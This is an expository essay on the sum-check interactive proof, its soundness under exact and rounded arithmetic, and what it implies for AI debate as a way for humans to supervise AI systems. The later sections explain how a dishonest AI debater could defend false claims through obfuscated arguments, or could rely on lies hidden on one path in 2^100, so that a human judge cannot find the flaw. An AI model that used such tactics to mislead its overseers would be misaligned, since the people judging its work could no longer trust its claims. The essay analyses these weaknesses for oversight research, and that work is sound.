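Suppose the prover claims 4 instead, which would mean that the formula has no majority. It can't send the correct polynomial, 2 + X, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. It might send the constant 2, since 2 + 2 = 4. The two polynomials are equal only at X = 0, so the prover's next claim is true only if the challenge is 0, which has probability 1/17. In that case, the prover can answer honestly from then on, and the verifier will accept.

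After any other challenge, the prover must defend another false claim. The table shows how the prover might continue if it receives the same challenges as before.

| Round | Challenge | Honest message | Honest value | False message | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 + X | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 + 3X | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 15 + 3X | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The false messages pass all the checks between rounds, since 1 + 1 = 2 and 9 + 9 = 18, which is 1 modulo 17. But the verifier computes g(3, 5, 4) = 10 itself, which does not match the 9 the prover committed to.

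The prover could have succeeded if it had known the first challenge in advance. The values of 15 + 8X at 0 and 1 sum to 4 modulo 17, and its value at 3 is 5, as with the correct polynomial. A prover that expected the challenge 3 could therefore send 15 + 8X, answer honestly in the other two rounds, and convince the verifier that the count is 4.

The degree check is just as important. Without it, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 16 that equals 2 + X everywhere except at X = 1, where its value is 2 instead of 3. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and the prover would escape detection with probability 16/17.

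A larger error in the claimed count is no easier to catch, because a finite field has no measure of how close two numbers are. For example, a prover that claims a count of 1 can send the constant 9, since 9 + 9 is 1 modulo 17. The constant equals 2 + X only at X = 7, so the prover again has a 1/17 chance of escaping in the first round.

The formula "(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99) OR x100" is true on 2^99 + 1 assignments, one more than half, and the honest first message is 2^98 + X. To deny the majority, a prover has to claim a count of at most 2^99. If it claims exactly 2^99, it might send the constant 2^98, which matches the honest message only at X = 0. The verifier picks X at random modulo a prime above 2^100, so it picks 0 with probability less than 10^-30. Sampling would need about 10^60 runs to settle the same question.

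### The soundness bound

The soundness error of an interactive proof is the greatest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. Let d be the highest degree of any variable in g. The sum-check protocol's soundness error is at most

nd / p

which is the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field.

To prove this, suppose the claim at the start of some round is false, and let s(X) be the polynomial that an honest prover would send in that round. Since s(0) + s(1) equals the true sum, not the claimed one, a prover that sends s fails the check. To pass, it has to send a different polynomial h(X) of degree at most d. The difference h − s is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d roots. The prover sends h before it sees the random challenge, so the probability that the challenge is one of these roots is at most d/p. If it isn't,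 h and s have different values at the challenge, and the next round also starts with a false claim.

If the claim is still false after the last round, the polynomial's value at rn differs from g(r1, …, rn), which the verifier computes itself, so the verifier rejects. A prover who starts with a false claim is therefore accepted only if ri is a root in at least one round i, and the probabilities of this over the n rounds add up to at most nd/p.

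The proof puts no limit on the prover's computing power. With unlimited time, a cheating prover can choose which challenges would let it escape detection, but it can choose at most d per round and can't influence which challenge the verifier picks.

Adding up the probabilities slightly overstates the prover's chances, because it counts cases where the prover is lucky in several rounds more than once. Levrat, Medevielle and Nardi (2025), in *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol*, give the sharper bound 1 − (1 − d/p)^n. For the running example modulo 17, the simple bound is 3/17, or 17.6%, and the sharper one is 16.6%. A prover that prepares one escape value in each round reaches the sharper bound exactly, so it can't be improved. The error is this large because the field is tiny. With a prime just above a million, the simple bound for the same formula would be about three in a million.

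The argument is short, but errors in published proof systems have been common, and some of them affected working software. Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, therefore checked the protocol's security in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every logical step. (In the version of the proof that they wrote out for human readers, one line has n where it should have d.)

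### From the count to PP

To decide a majority, the verifier makes one more comparison. The prover states the number N of satisfying assignments, the verifier checks that N is greater than 2^(n−1), and the two then run the sum-check protocol to verify N. In the running example, the prover states 5, which is more than 4.

If more than half of the assignments satisfy the formula, the honest prover states the true count and the verifier always accepts. Otherwise, any count above 2^(n−1) that a prover claims is false, so the verifier accepts it with probability at most nd/p. Majority satisfiability is PP-complete, so every problem in PP has an interactive proof.

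The count may exceed half of all assignments by only one, but the verifier accepts with probability either 1 or close to 0. The protocol thus turns an exact threshold question about the formula into a gapped question about the verifier's coin flips.

A prover can also use an exact count to establish the opposite answer, which the hashing protocol cannot do. The prover shows that a formula has no majority by proving a count of 2^(n−1) or less, and that a formula is unsatisfiable by proving a count of 0.

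Lund and colleagues state their main theorem for the whole class P^#P. The verifier runs the polynomial-time algorithm itself, and whenever a step requires a count, the prover supplies the count and proves that it is correct. By Toda's theorem, P^#P contains the polynomial hierarchy, so every problem in the hierarchy has an interactive proof. The theorem was surprising partly because it does not relativize. Fortnow and Michael Sipser had already constructed an oracle relative to which some co-NP problems (complements of NP problems) have no interactive proofs.

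### What the protocol costs

The verifier's work grows in proportion to the length of the formula, counting each field operation as one step. Suppose a formula has 100 variables, which appear 1,000 times in total. The degrees of the variables then add up to at most 1,000, so the prover sends at most 1,100 field elements over 100 rounds, or about 14 kilobytes. The verifier sends one field element per round. The soundness error is below 10^-27.

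The prover does much more work than the verifier. Its first message is a sum over all settings of the other n − 1 variables, which takes about 2^n evaluations of the polynomial if the prover computes it directly. Later messages take less computation because each challenge halves the number of terms. In the running example, the prover evaluates g at 8 points in the first round, 4 in the second and 2 in the third, for a total of 14, while simply counting takes 8. At a billion evaluations per second, a prover would need about 40 trillion years to make 2^100 evaluations.

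Georgetown University's *Lecture 5* calls the protocol impractical for this reason, and says the running time is unavoidable because nobody knew how to count in less than 2^n time. OpenAI's counting algorithm for k-CNFs has since removed that reason for formulas with short clauses, though only in theory. Whatever algorithm it uses, the prover must be able to count satisfying assignments, because the values of its first message at 0 and 1 add up to their number. It needs little more power than that, since it can produce all its messages with polynomially many calls to a #P function.

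Lund and colleagues point out that the prover in their protocol only answers questions about permanents, so a user can test a program that supposedly computes permanents by running the verifier with the program as the prover. A wrong answer will almost certainly lead to a contradiction. They also conclude that if #P functions had polynomial-size circuits, P^#P would lie in MA, because a prover could send such a circuit in a single message and the verifier could then use it in place of the prover.

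When the count is easy to compute, the prover can be fast too. *Lecture 5* applies sum-check to the number of triangles in a graph with n vertices. The count is a sum over triples of vertices, which becomes a sum over the values of about 3 log₂ n binary variables when each vertex is written in binary. The prover needs on the order of n³ steps and the verifier on the order of n², which is proportional to the size of the table that describes the graph. In timings from the same notes for multiplying two 1024 × 1024 matrices, a simple program took 2.17 seconds, the prover took another 0.03 seconds to prove the result, and the verifier took 0.09 seconds to check it.

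Sum-check is still used to verify exact counts. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (Jauregui and Miyamoto, 2026) applies it to a network in which each computer can communicate only with its neighbors and a prover. Together, the computers verify the exact number of copies of a given pattern in the network. For n computers and a pattern with k nodes, the protocol computes modulo a prime larger than n^k, so every possible count has a different remainder.

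Sum-check also has the drawback of needing one round for every variable, while hashing protocols need only a constant number. Lund and colleagues note that a constant-round proof for the permanent would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, so some growth with the size of the input is probably necessary. Levrat and colleagues reduce the number of rounds to about log n by splitting the variables into two halves and merging the resulting claims. But the prover's messages are then polynomials in many variables, which can be too long for the verifier to read, so the verifier looks up only a few of their values. A cryptographic commitment prevents the prover from changing the polynomials afterwards.

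### From counting to PSPACE

On December 26, 1989, less than two weeks after the e-mail from Chicago, Shamir announced that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof. The standard complete problem for PSPACE is to decide whether a formula is true when "for every" or "there is" precedes each of its variables, with any number of alternations. Shamir (1992), *IP = PSPACE*, replaces each "there is" with a sum over the values 0 and 1, as in counting, and each "for every" with a product over the same values. The statement is true exactly when the resulting number is not zero. For example, "x and y differ" becomes x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y. The statement "for every x there is a y that differs from it" is true, and adding over y and then multiplying over x gives 1 × 1 = 1. The statement "there is a y that differs from every x" is false, and multiplying over x and then adding over y gives 0 + 0 =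 0.

Each product multiplies two polynomials of the same degree, so it can double the degree of every remaining variable. After 30 products, the degree could exceed a billion, and the prover's messages would be too long to send. Babai explains that Shamir avoided this by modifying the statement. After each "for every", the modified statement introduces new names for the earlier variables and adds conditions that make the new variables equal to the old ones. Each variable then passes through at most two products, so the degrees stay proportional to the length of the original statement. The final number can have exponentially many digits, but if it isn't zero, some prime of manageable size doesn't divide it, and the prover supplies one. A dishonest prover can't make zero look nonzero by choosing a different prime, because zero is zero modulo every prime. Alexander Shen later found a simpler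 method, which adds steps during the protocol to bring the degrees back down.

Every problem that has an interactive proof is in PSPACE, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work through every possible exchange, one at a time, and calculate the highest probability with which any prover could make the verifier accept. The converse also holds, so the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly the problems in PSPACE.

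## What rounding does to the interactive proof

The sum-check protocol uses exact arithmetic modulo a prime, but most numerical software works with rounded real numbers. A double-precision number has 53 significant binary digits, and the computer rounds the result of every operation to fit. Because of this rounding, the order of operations can change the result. For example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes out as 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes out as 1. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, EUROCRYPT 2026) points out that programmers usually can't control the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, so the same program can give different results on identical hardware.

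The usual way to verify such a computation is to convert the data to scaled integers and run an exact proof in a finite field. The proof shows that the prover carried out one particular rounded computation correctly, but not that its result is close to the true value.

The soundness proof still works over the real numbers if the arithmetic is exact and the verifier picks its challenges from a large finite set, because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d real or complex roots. But the numbers get longer in every round, and with n variables and challenges of λ bits, they reach about ndλ bits by the end. Rounding keeps them short, but an honest prover's messages then no longer match exactly, so the verifier has to accept small mismatches.

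### How a prover exploits the tolerance

A nonzero polynomial has few roots, but it can be small at many points. Suppose a prover claims that the running example, "(x1 AND x2) OR x3", has 4 satisfying assignments instead of 5, and the verifier picks its challenges at random between 0 and 1. The honest first message is 2 + X. The prover sends 1 + 2X instead, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, as required. The two polynomials differ by 1 − X, so after the challenge 0.6 the prover's claim is wrong by only 0.4. The prover can do the same in the other rounds:

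| Round | Challenge | Honest message | Honest value | False message | False value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2 + X | 2.6 | 1 + 2X | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 + 0.6X | 1.42 | 0.6 + X | 1.3 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.42 + 0.58X | 0.884 | 0.3 + 0.7X | 0.86 | 0.024 |

The false messages pass every check between rounds exactly, and only the final evaluation shows a mismatch. Over random challenges, a verifier that tolerates errors of up to 0.05 in that evaluation accepts the false messages about 42% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.001, it accepts them about 3% of the time.

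In a finite field, a prover can't make partial progress like this. With real numbers, each round multiplies the error by a random factor, so the error can become tiny without any especially lucky challenge. With 100 variables, the same strategy typically shrinks an error of one assignment to about 10^-43. If the prover instead divides its error equally between the two halves of the sum, the error halves in every round, whatever the challenge is.

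### Sum-check with tolerances

Bitan and colleagues keep the messages of the exact protocol and relax the checks. The verifier tolerates a mismatch of δ in the first round, δ/2 in the second, δ/4 in the third and so on, down to δ/2^n in the final evaluation. The tolerance halves because a prover can halve its error in every round.

Inequalities that go back to a 1936 result by Evgeny Remez limit the rest of the shrinkage. They show that a low-degree polynomial that is large somewhere can be small on only a limited part of its domain. The bounds are better for complex numbers than for real ones, so the verifier picks its challenges from the N-th roots of unity, which are N equally spaced points on the circle of complex numbers with absolute value 1.

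Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, prove a simple inequality of this kind. Let M be the largest absolute value that a polynomial of degree d reaches on the unit circle. At a random N-th root of unity, its absolute value is at most αM with probability at most

d(α^(1/d) + 1/N)

The polynomial is a constant times a product of factors, one for each root. The product can be that small only if at least one factor is small, so the challenge must lie on a short arc near one of the roots. The bound gets weaker for higher degrees because several roots can lie close together. For example, X − 1 is below a ten-thousandth of its maximum on only 0.006% of the circle, but (X − 1)^4 is below the same fraction of its maximum on 6.4%.

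Suppose the prover's initial claim is wrong by more than Δ. Bitan and colleagues prove that the verifier accepts with probability at most

nd/|S| + 2^n × ((n + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

where |S| is the number of possible challenges and c depends on the degree. It is about 2d for complex numbers and 3d for real ones. The first term is the soundness error of the exact protocol. The second accounts for gradual shrinkage, and it gets smaller as Δ grows, so larger lies are easier to catch, unlike in a finite field. The proof follows the combined shrinkage over all rounds. Bounding each round separately would also work, but Δ/δ would then have to grow like (4n)^O(nd) instead of 2^O(nd).

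One example is a data owner who wants to prove that two data sets, stored at two hospitals, are uncorrelated. Each data set is a list of 2^30 numbers, about a billion, and the claim is that the sum of the products of matching entries is close to zero. This is a sum over 30 binary variables of a polynomial with degree 2 in each. The verifier's checks must be far more precise than the conclusion they support. Δ has to be 2^111 times δ to limit a dishonest prover's chance of success to one half, and 2^227 times δ to limit it to 2^-30.

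These figures assume that the verifier sends fresh random challenges. Many applications instead compute each challenge as a cryptographic hash of the messages so far, which lets the prover produce the whole proof alone. A dishonest prover can then try many messages in each round and keep one whose hash is favorable. Bitan and colleagues describe an attack in which each attempt at a round succeeds with probability roughly (δ/Δ)^(1/(nd)). With the 227-bit setting this is about 7%, so about 14 attempts per round, or 420 in total, would probably be enough. Against fresh challenges, the same prover would succeed less than once in a billion tries.

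### Checking a circuit layer by layer

Sum-check ends with the verifier evaluating a polynomial at one point. If the polynomial describes the output of a deep circuit, this can be as much work as running the circuit. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum avoided the problem by using sum-check once per layer. A polynomial encodes all the values in a layer, and each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. Starting from the claimed output, each run of sum-check turns a claim about one layer into claims about two values of the polynomial for the layer below. The verifier merges these into one claim and continues until it reaches the inputs, which it knows, so it can check the last claim itself.

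Bitan and colleagues left open whether this protocol had an approximate version, and Das and colleagues developed one. The main difficulty was the merging step. The 2008 protocol picks a random point on the line through the two evaluation points, but the error bounds hold on the unit circle, and points on that line are generally not on the circle. For instance, the midpoint between 1 and −1 is 0. An error that is large on the circle can nearly vanish inside it. The polynomial X^50, for example, has absolute value 1 on the circle but is only about 10^-15 at 1/2.

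Das and colleagues therefore label the gates with roots of unity. In the simplest case, the binary label 0110 becomes (1, −1, −1, 1). If the prover claims that the two values are a and b, the verifier picks a random root of unity λ and continues with a + λb. Both evaluation points stay the same. The prover has to send a and b before it learns λ, so it can't choose errors in them that will cancel.

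The verifier must also ensure that a large error in the output is still noticeable at the inputs. Let Δ0 be the allowance for rounding at each step. The last check rejects any claim whose error exceeds 5Δ0. Das and colleagues work backward from there, calculating how large an error must be before each step to remain above the threshold after it. Suppose every variable takes two values, the polynomials have degree 1, and the verifier accepts a risk of about 1% per round. A threshold of t after a round then requires a threshold of 7Δ0 + 200(t + Δ0) before it. The threshold is 1,207Δ0 one round before the last check and 241,607Δ0 two rounds before it. Δ0 must be small enough that the threshold at the output is at most Δ.

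The number of bits needed to separate Δ0 from Δ grows in proportion to circuit depth, up to a logarithmic factor, but can still be very large. For a circuit of depth 20 with 65,536 gates per layer, values no larger than 1 and a soundness error of 1%, the published formula gives about 42,000 bits. This much precision is sufficient but may not be necessary. So far, the result shows that the method is feasible more than that it is practical.

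The running times have the same form as in the exact protocol. For circuits whose wiring follows a simple enough rule, the verifier's time is proportional to the number of inputs times a polynomial in the depth, the logarithm of the circuit's size, and the number of bits. The prover's time is polynomial in the circuit's size and the number of bits. If the prover already has accurate values for all S gates, it can compute its messages with about S log S operations.

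### The verified statement has a gap

Das and colleagues define approximate verification as a promise problem. The verifier always accepts an honest prover if the claimed output is within Δ0 of the true one and almost always rejects if the error exceeds Δ, with no guarantee in between. The approximate sum-check protocol has the same structure, with tolerances δ and Δ. Both protocols therefore verify a gapped statement, distinguishing claimed values close to the true one from those clearly far from it.

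Whether such a statement can settle a majority depends on Δ. The formula "(x1 AND x2 AND … AND x99) OR x100" is true with a probability only 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31, above one half. Double-precision numbers just above one half are 2^-53 apart, or about 1.1 × 10^-16. A computer therefore stores this probability as exactly one half, and about 140 trillion different counts correspond to each number it can store in that range. (It can store 2^-100 by itself without trouble. The information is lost when it adds this to a much larger number.)

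A proof that a probability is within 10^-16 of a claimed value would still be useful, since sampling would need about 10^32 runs to reach that precision. But it couldn't show that a majority of assignments satisfy this formula.

### Does PP need exact arithmetic?

The published bounds show that rounded arithmetic is enough to verify exact threshold questions. A count is a whole number, so a claimed count is either right or wrong by at least 1. With Δ = 1/2, no claimed count can be wrong by an amount between the two tolerances, so the promise always holds and the approximate protocol verifies the count exactly.

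The bound of Bitan and colleagues gives the precision this takes. The polynomial for the 100-variable formula has degree 1 in each variable, so c is about 1.66. Reducing the second term of the bound to 1% requires δ to be about 2^-185. The tolerance in the final check is 2^100 times smaller, or about 2^-285, and the rounding errors have to be slightly smaller than that. The numbers also need around 100 bits before the binary point. In total, this is roughly 400 bits, or seven 64-bit words per real number. (A complex number consists of two.)

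Formulas with repeated variables need more bits. If each of the 100 variables appears ten times, the same calculation gives about 2,700 bits after the binary point. In general, for a soundness error of 2^-λ, this number grows roughly like d(n + λ). The number of bits before the point grows at most in proportion to the formula's length, so polynomially many bits in total are always enough.

For any problem that an algorithm can solve with s bits of memory, Das and colleagues construct a circuit whose gates take only the values −1, 0 and 1 and whose output is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The approximate protocol with Δ = 1/4 distinguishes the two outputs using numbers whose length is polynomial in s. The prover's time is exponential in s, but the verifier's time and the communication are polynomial in s and the input length. When s is polynomial in the input length, the result covers all of PSPACE,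 which includes PP. It works even for a majority of one assignment, because the circuit does the counting and comparison, and its two possible outputs differ by 1.

Verifying an exact threshold question through the count requires a resolution finer than 2^-n in the probability, but it does not require a finite field. A finite field gives that resolution with smaller numbers, which in the example have 101 bits instead of 400. The approximate version of sum-check still has one exact step, in which the prover must state the count as a whole number and the verifier must compare it with 2^99.

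### Probabilities stated by people and language models

Higher precision helps here because every term in the count is exactly 0 or 1, so we can compute as many correct digits as we need. A person's estimate of a probability can't be extended this way. Someone who answers in whole percentages chooses among 101 values, which is less than 7 bits of information. For a formula with 100 variables, one percentage point covers about 10^28 possible counts. A language model can print a probability to 31 decimal places, but those digits aren't necessarily accurate.

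Calculating more precisely doesn't correct errors in the inputs. If each of the 2^100 terms were a judgment 0.01 too high, even perfect addition would give a sum about 10^28 too high. Accurate inputs also matter in the circuit protocol. For a circuit with a million gates and values no larger than 1, the fast prover of Das and colleagues needs gate values accurate to about 49 more bits than the messages it sends.

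Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend being suspicious of any argument whose conclusion depends very precisely on many imprecise judgments. If the judgments are accurate only to within a percentage point, the verifier cannot detect a majority of one assignment in 2^100, however many bits it uses.

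## Why bounded debaters and human judges cannot use the exact proof

Even if human judgments were perfectly accurate and all arithmetic were exact, AI debaters and a human judge couldn't use sum-check to settle every exact threshold question. The prover has to know the exact count, which no polynomial-time system can compute for every formula unless PP equals BPP. More computing power would help the prover, but it wouldn't help the judge, who has to evaluate the formula's polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. If part of the formula stands for a person's opinion, nobody can ask the person about such inputs.

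### Simulating a polynomial-time prover

Suppose a PP-complete problem had an interactive proof whose honest prover ran in polynomial time. The verifier could then manage without the prover:

1. Run the verifier's program and the honest prover's program on one computer, passing the messages between them.
2. Output the verifier's decision.

If the correct answer is yes, the honest prover convinces the verifier with probability at least two thirds. If it is no, every prover, including the honest prover's program, fails with probability at least two thirds. The combined program therefore runs in polynomial time and errs with probability at most one third on every input, so the problem is in BPP. Since every problem in PP reduces to it, PP would equal BPP.

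The argument doesn't depend on the number of rounds or on whether the verifier hides its coin flips. It also covers proofs that are secure only against polynomial-time cheaters, because the honest prover's program runs in polynomial time too.

The same argument applies to debates. Suppose Alice has a polynomial-time strategy that usually wins whenever the answer is yes, and Bob has one that usually wins whenever the answer is no. A single program can play the two strategies against each other and report the winner, so this problem is also in BPP.

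A similar limit applies to provers with an oracle. If the honest prover is a polynomial-time program with a PP oracle, a verifier with the same oracle can simulate it, so it can prove only problems in BPP^PP. Sum-check reaches this limit. According to Arvind, Kobler and Schuler's *On Helping and Interactive Proof Systems*, provers with the power of PP can prove exactly the problems in this class, and several such provers can prove no more than a single one can.

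A polynomial-time prover can still save the verifier a lot of work on problems already in BPP, as it does for matrix multiplication. A debater can also handle small formulas. At a billion evaluations per second, it can count the satisfying assignments of a 40-variable formula by brute force in about 18 minutes, but a 60-variable formula would take about 37 years.

### Debaters with built-in knowledge

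A trained AI system may contain the results of far more computation than it performs when it answers a question. Complexity theorists model such stored knowledge with polynomial-size circuits, one for each input length, which may have taken any amount of time to find. The verifier doesn't have the circuit, so it can't simulate the prover on its own.

However, the prover can send the circuit, and the verifier can run sum-check with the circuit in place of the prover. Sum-check works against any prover, so a faulty circuit does no harm, even if the prover chose it to deceive the verifier. Therefore, if every problem in PP had polynomial-size circuits, PP would equal MA, the class of problems with a one-message proof and a randomized check. Lund and colleagues showed that P^#P would also equal MA, so by Toda's theorem the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

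Such a collapse is unlikely, but nobody has proved that PP lacks polynomial-size circuits. In *Algebrization*, Aaronson and Wigderson cite the much weaker theorem that PP doesn't have linear-size circuits. Even that theorem needs a proof that doesn't relativize, because *Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* constructs an oracle relative to which PP does have linear-size circuits.

A very small amount of stored knowledge doesn't help. If the prover's knowledge fits in 20 bits, the verifier can reduce its error by repetition, then try all of the roughly one million possibilities and accept if any of them convinces it. Arvind and colleagues prove this in general for knowledge that grows only logarithmically with the input size, and conclude that if such knowledge were enough to solve PP, then PP would equal BPP. The weights of a modern neural network take up billions of bits, far too many to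 try every possibility.

A trained debater might only need to be right on most inputs, but Richard Lipton showed in 1991 that this is hardly any easier than being right on all of them when computing permanents modulo a large prime. To find the permanent of an n × n matrix A, we can choose a random matrix R and ask the debater for the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and so on up to A + (n + 1)R. Each of these matrices is uniformly random on its own. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial in t of degree at most n, so the n + 1 answers determine its value at t = 0, which is the permanent of A. If the debater is right about 99.9% of random 100 × 100 matrices, all 101 answers are correct with probability at least 89%. Typical random permanents are therefore about as hard as the worst ones, though this doesn't mean that the formulas people care about are hard.

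### The counting debate

Two debaters with unlimited computing power can settle an exact count without polynomials. Suppose Alice makes a claim about a formula with n variables, and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice states the number N of satisfying assignments.
2. Alice splits N into the number with x1 false and the number with x1 true. The judge checks that the two add up to N.
3. Bob picks one of the halves, and Alice splits its number in the same way according to x2. They continue until every variable has a value.
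4. Alice's last claim is that the formula is true, or false, on a single assignment. The judge evaluates the formula there, and Alice wins if the claim is correct.

If N is correct, Alice can give true numbers throughout, and Bob can't win. If N is wrong but her numbers for the two halves add up to N, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob picks a wrong one each time, so the last claim is also wrong.

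For example, suppose Alice claims that "(x1 AND x2) OR x3" has 4 satisfying assignments instead of 5. The formula has 2 satisfying assignments with x1 false and 3 with x1 true. Alice might claim 2 and 2, so Bob picks the half with x1 true. That half has 1 satisfying assignment with x2 false and 2 with x2 true. Alice claims 1 and 1, and Bob picks the half with x2 true. Both remaining assignments satisfy the formula, but to match her count of 1, Alice must claim that only one does. Bob picks the other, and the judge sees that it satisfies the formula too.

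A formula with 100 variables takes 100 rounds. The judge does 100 additions and evaluates the formula once. To decide a majority, the judge also compares N with 2^99.

| | Sum-check | Counting debate |
|---|---|---|
| Provers | one | two, competing |
| Choice of the next claim | a random field element | Bob's choice of a half |
| Final check | the polynomial at a point in the field | the formula on one assignment |
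| Probability of accepting a false count | at most nd/p | zero, if Bob plays perfectly |

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems. They proved that, with computationally unlimited debaters and a polynomial-time judge, debate can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Their proof uses the same PSPACE-complete problem as Shamir's. Alice chooses the values of the "there is" variables, Bob chooses those of the "for every" variables, and the judge then evaluates the formula. The counting debate has the same form, since Alice's claim is true if there is a split such that, for every half Bob might pick, there is a further split, and so on. Debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that interactive proofs can't.

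### A lie on one path in 2^100

Let F be a formula with 100 variables and exactly one satisfying assignment. The formula "y OR F" is then true on 2^100 + 1 of its 2^101 assignments, one more than half. Suppose Alice claims that exactly half, 2^100, are satisfying. She splits this into 2^100 with y true, which is correct, and 0 with y false, where the correct count is 1. From then on she splits each 0 into 0 and 0, so the lie takes no computation.

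Bob can see that the error, if there is one, must be in the half with y false. He then has to make 100 correct choices in a row to reach the only assignment that contradicts Alice. If he can't work out the correct choices, he can only guess, and he succeeds with probability 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31.

Larger lies are easier to find. Suppose Alice's answers to every possible sequence of Bob's choices are fixed. All her splits add up, so if her total is wrong by D assignments, at least D of her possible final claims must be false. Bob therefore catches her with probability at least D/2^n if he picks at random.

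Limited computing power is also a problem for an honest Alice, because she has to state the exact count for every half that Bob picks. By the simulation argument, no other protocol with polynomial-time debaters can avoid this problem for all formulas unless PP equals BPP.

### Obfuscated arguments

The same difficulty occurs in debates that don't involve counting. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts, so that both debaters know some part must be wrong but neither knows which. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program is probably full of bugs, but the reviewer can't say where, and the programmer may not know either.

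Beth Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after experiments with Paul Christiano and others in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater seemed able to make an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying.

Factoring is a simple example. Suppose a number is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, but Alice claims that it is prime. She argues that it has no factor between 2 and some value X, and none between X and the square root of the number. If Bob challenges either part, she splits that range in the same way. This is a counting debate in which Alice claims a count of 0 factors and the true count is 1. Bob can run a fast primality test and be practically certain that Alice is wrong. But to choose the half that contains the factor about 1,024 times in a row, he would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that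 on ordinary computers.

If Bob instead explains why the primality test is reliable, Alice can reply that one of his steps must be wrong, without saying which. The judge then has to compare two long arguments, each of which the other debater says has an error somewhere.

Logic alone can produce such arguments. To defend a false claim C, Alice picks an unrelated statement A that both debaters think is about 50% likely, and claims both "A" and "if A then C". Exactly one of these is false, and which one depends on A. She can split any claim X in a similar way, by picking another uncertain statement B and claiming "if B then X" and "if (if B then X) then X". Both are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false. After 20 rounds of splitting, the argument has about a million claims, and only one of them is false. A judge who checks 1,000 at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding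 it.

Bob could try to expose Alice by testing her. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice, with no memory of the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain range. A wrong answer would show that she can't do what her argument requires. But she might say that she doesn't know, and Bob can't always make up a problem whose answer he knows, because for some cryptographic puzzles, creating a solved example is as hard as solving one.

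Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. In effect, one debater must be able to write out the whole argument in a form that a weak checker can verify.

Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in 2025, saw two ways the problem of obfuscated arguments might be resolved. Such arguments may be rare in practice, or a protocol may be able to distinguish cases where the debaters would know where to look for a flaw from cases where they wouldn't. Barnes did not think the protocol in the post solved the original examples.

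### Evaluating human judgment at field elements

Even with unlimited computing power, a single prover can't use sum-check on a formula that contains human judgment. Suppose a contract has two optional clauses, and J(x1, x2) is 1 if a particular person considers the contract fair with that choice of clauses. The rules for turning formulas into polynomials cover AND, OR and NOT, but not J. There is still a polynomial that agrees with J on yes-or-no inputs:

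J(0,0)(1 − X1)(1 − X2) + J(0,1)(1 − X1)X2 + J(1,0)X1(1 − X2) + J(1,1)X1X2

If the verifier's random challenges modulo 17 are 3 and 5, the last step of sum-check requires the value of this polynomial at (3, 5), which is

8J(0,0) + 7J(0,1) + 5J(1,0) + 15J(1,1)

Nobody can ask the person whether the contract is fair when x1 is 3 and x2 is 5. The judge can only compute the value from all four yes-or-no answers, and changing any one of them changes the result. With 100 optional clauses, computing the value requires all 2^100 answers, unless one of the challenges is 0 or 1. The prover can state a value, but the judge has no way to check it.

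A language model trained to imitate the person might output a number for the input (3, 5). But the proof works only if the model's outputs at all such points fit one low-degree polynomial, and there is no reason to expect that.

The counting debate avoids this difficulty because it ends with one actual contract. The judge asks the person whether that contract is fair, and the answer settles the debate.

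### The argument for relativization

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute argued in 2025 that an interactive proof must relativize, or work with any oracle, to be relevant to AI safety. They reasoned that people resemble oracles because we can't write human judgment as a circuit and turn it into a polynomial. *How to Avoid Debate* starts from this requirement in its search for single-prover proofs.

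Irving and Marshall call the requirement a heuristic, and they don't apply it to settings where the checker isn't human. They also say that meeting it isn't enough. The counting debate, for example, works with any oracle but doesn't help a Bob who can't find the false path.

Interactive proofs for co-NP don't relativize, as the contract example shows. Suppose there are 100 optional clauses and the prover claims, correctly, that the person would consider all 2^100 versions fair. Suppose also that the honest prover convinces the judge, who asks the person at most a million questions. Then there is some version that the judge asks about with probability at most 10^6 / 2^100, or about 8 × 10^-25. Now replace the person with one who considers only that version unfair. If the prover behaves as before, the judge will almost certainly see no difference, and will accept with practically the same probability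 even though the claim is now false.

Sipser and Fortnow (1988), in *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, constructed an oracle relative to which some co-NP problem has no interactive proof. The proof that co-NP is contained in PP relativizes, so some PP problem also has no interactive proof relative to that oracle.

Sipser and Fortnow then conjectured that some co-NP problems have no interactive proofs even without an oracle. The sum-check protocol, discovered the following year, disproved this. Their oracle result remained valid, but it did not apply to verifiers that can read the formula.

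The failure also occurs with oracles that aren't specially designed. Researchers proved in 1994 that, with probability one, some PSPACE problem has no interactive proof relative to a random oracle. Fortnow warns in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* against using random oracles to draw conclusions about computation without an oracle. That warning applies less strongly here because the oracle represents the person whose judgment the proof is about.

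### Computations that are easy for the prover

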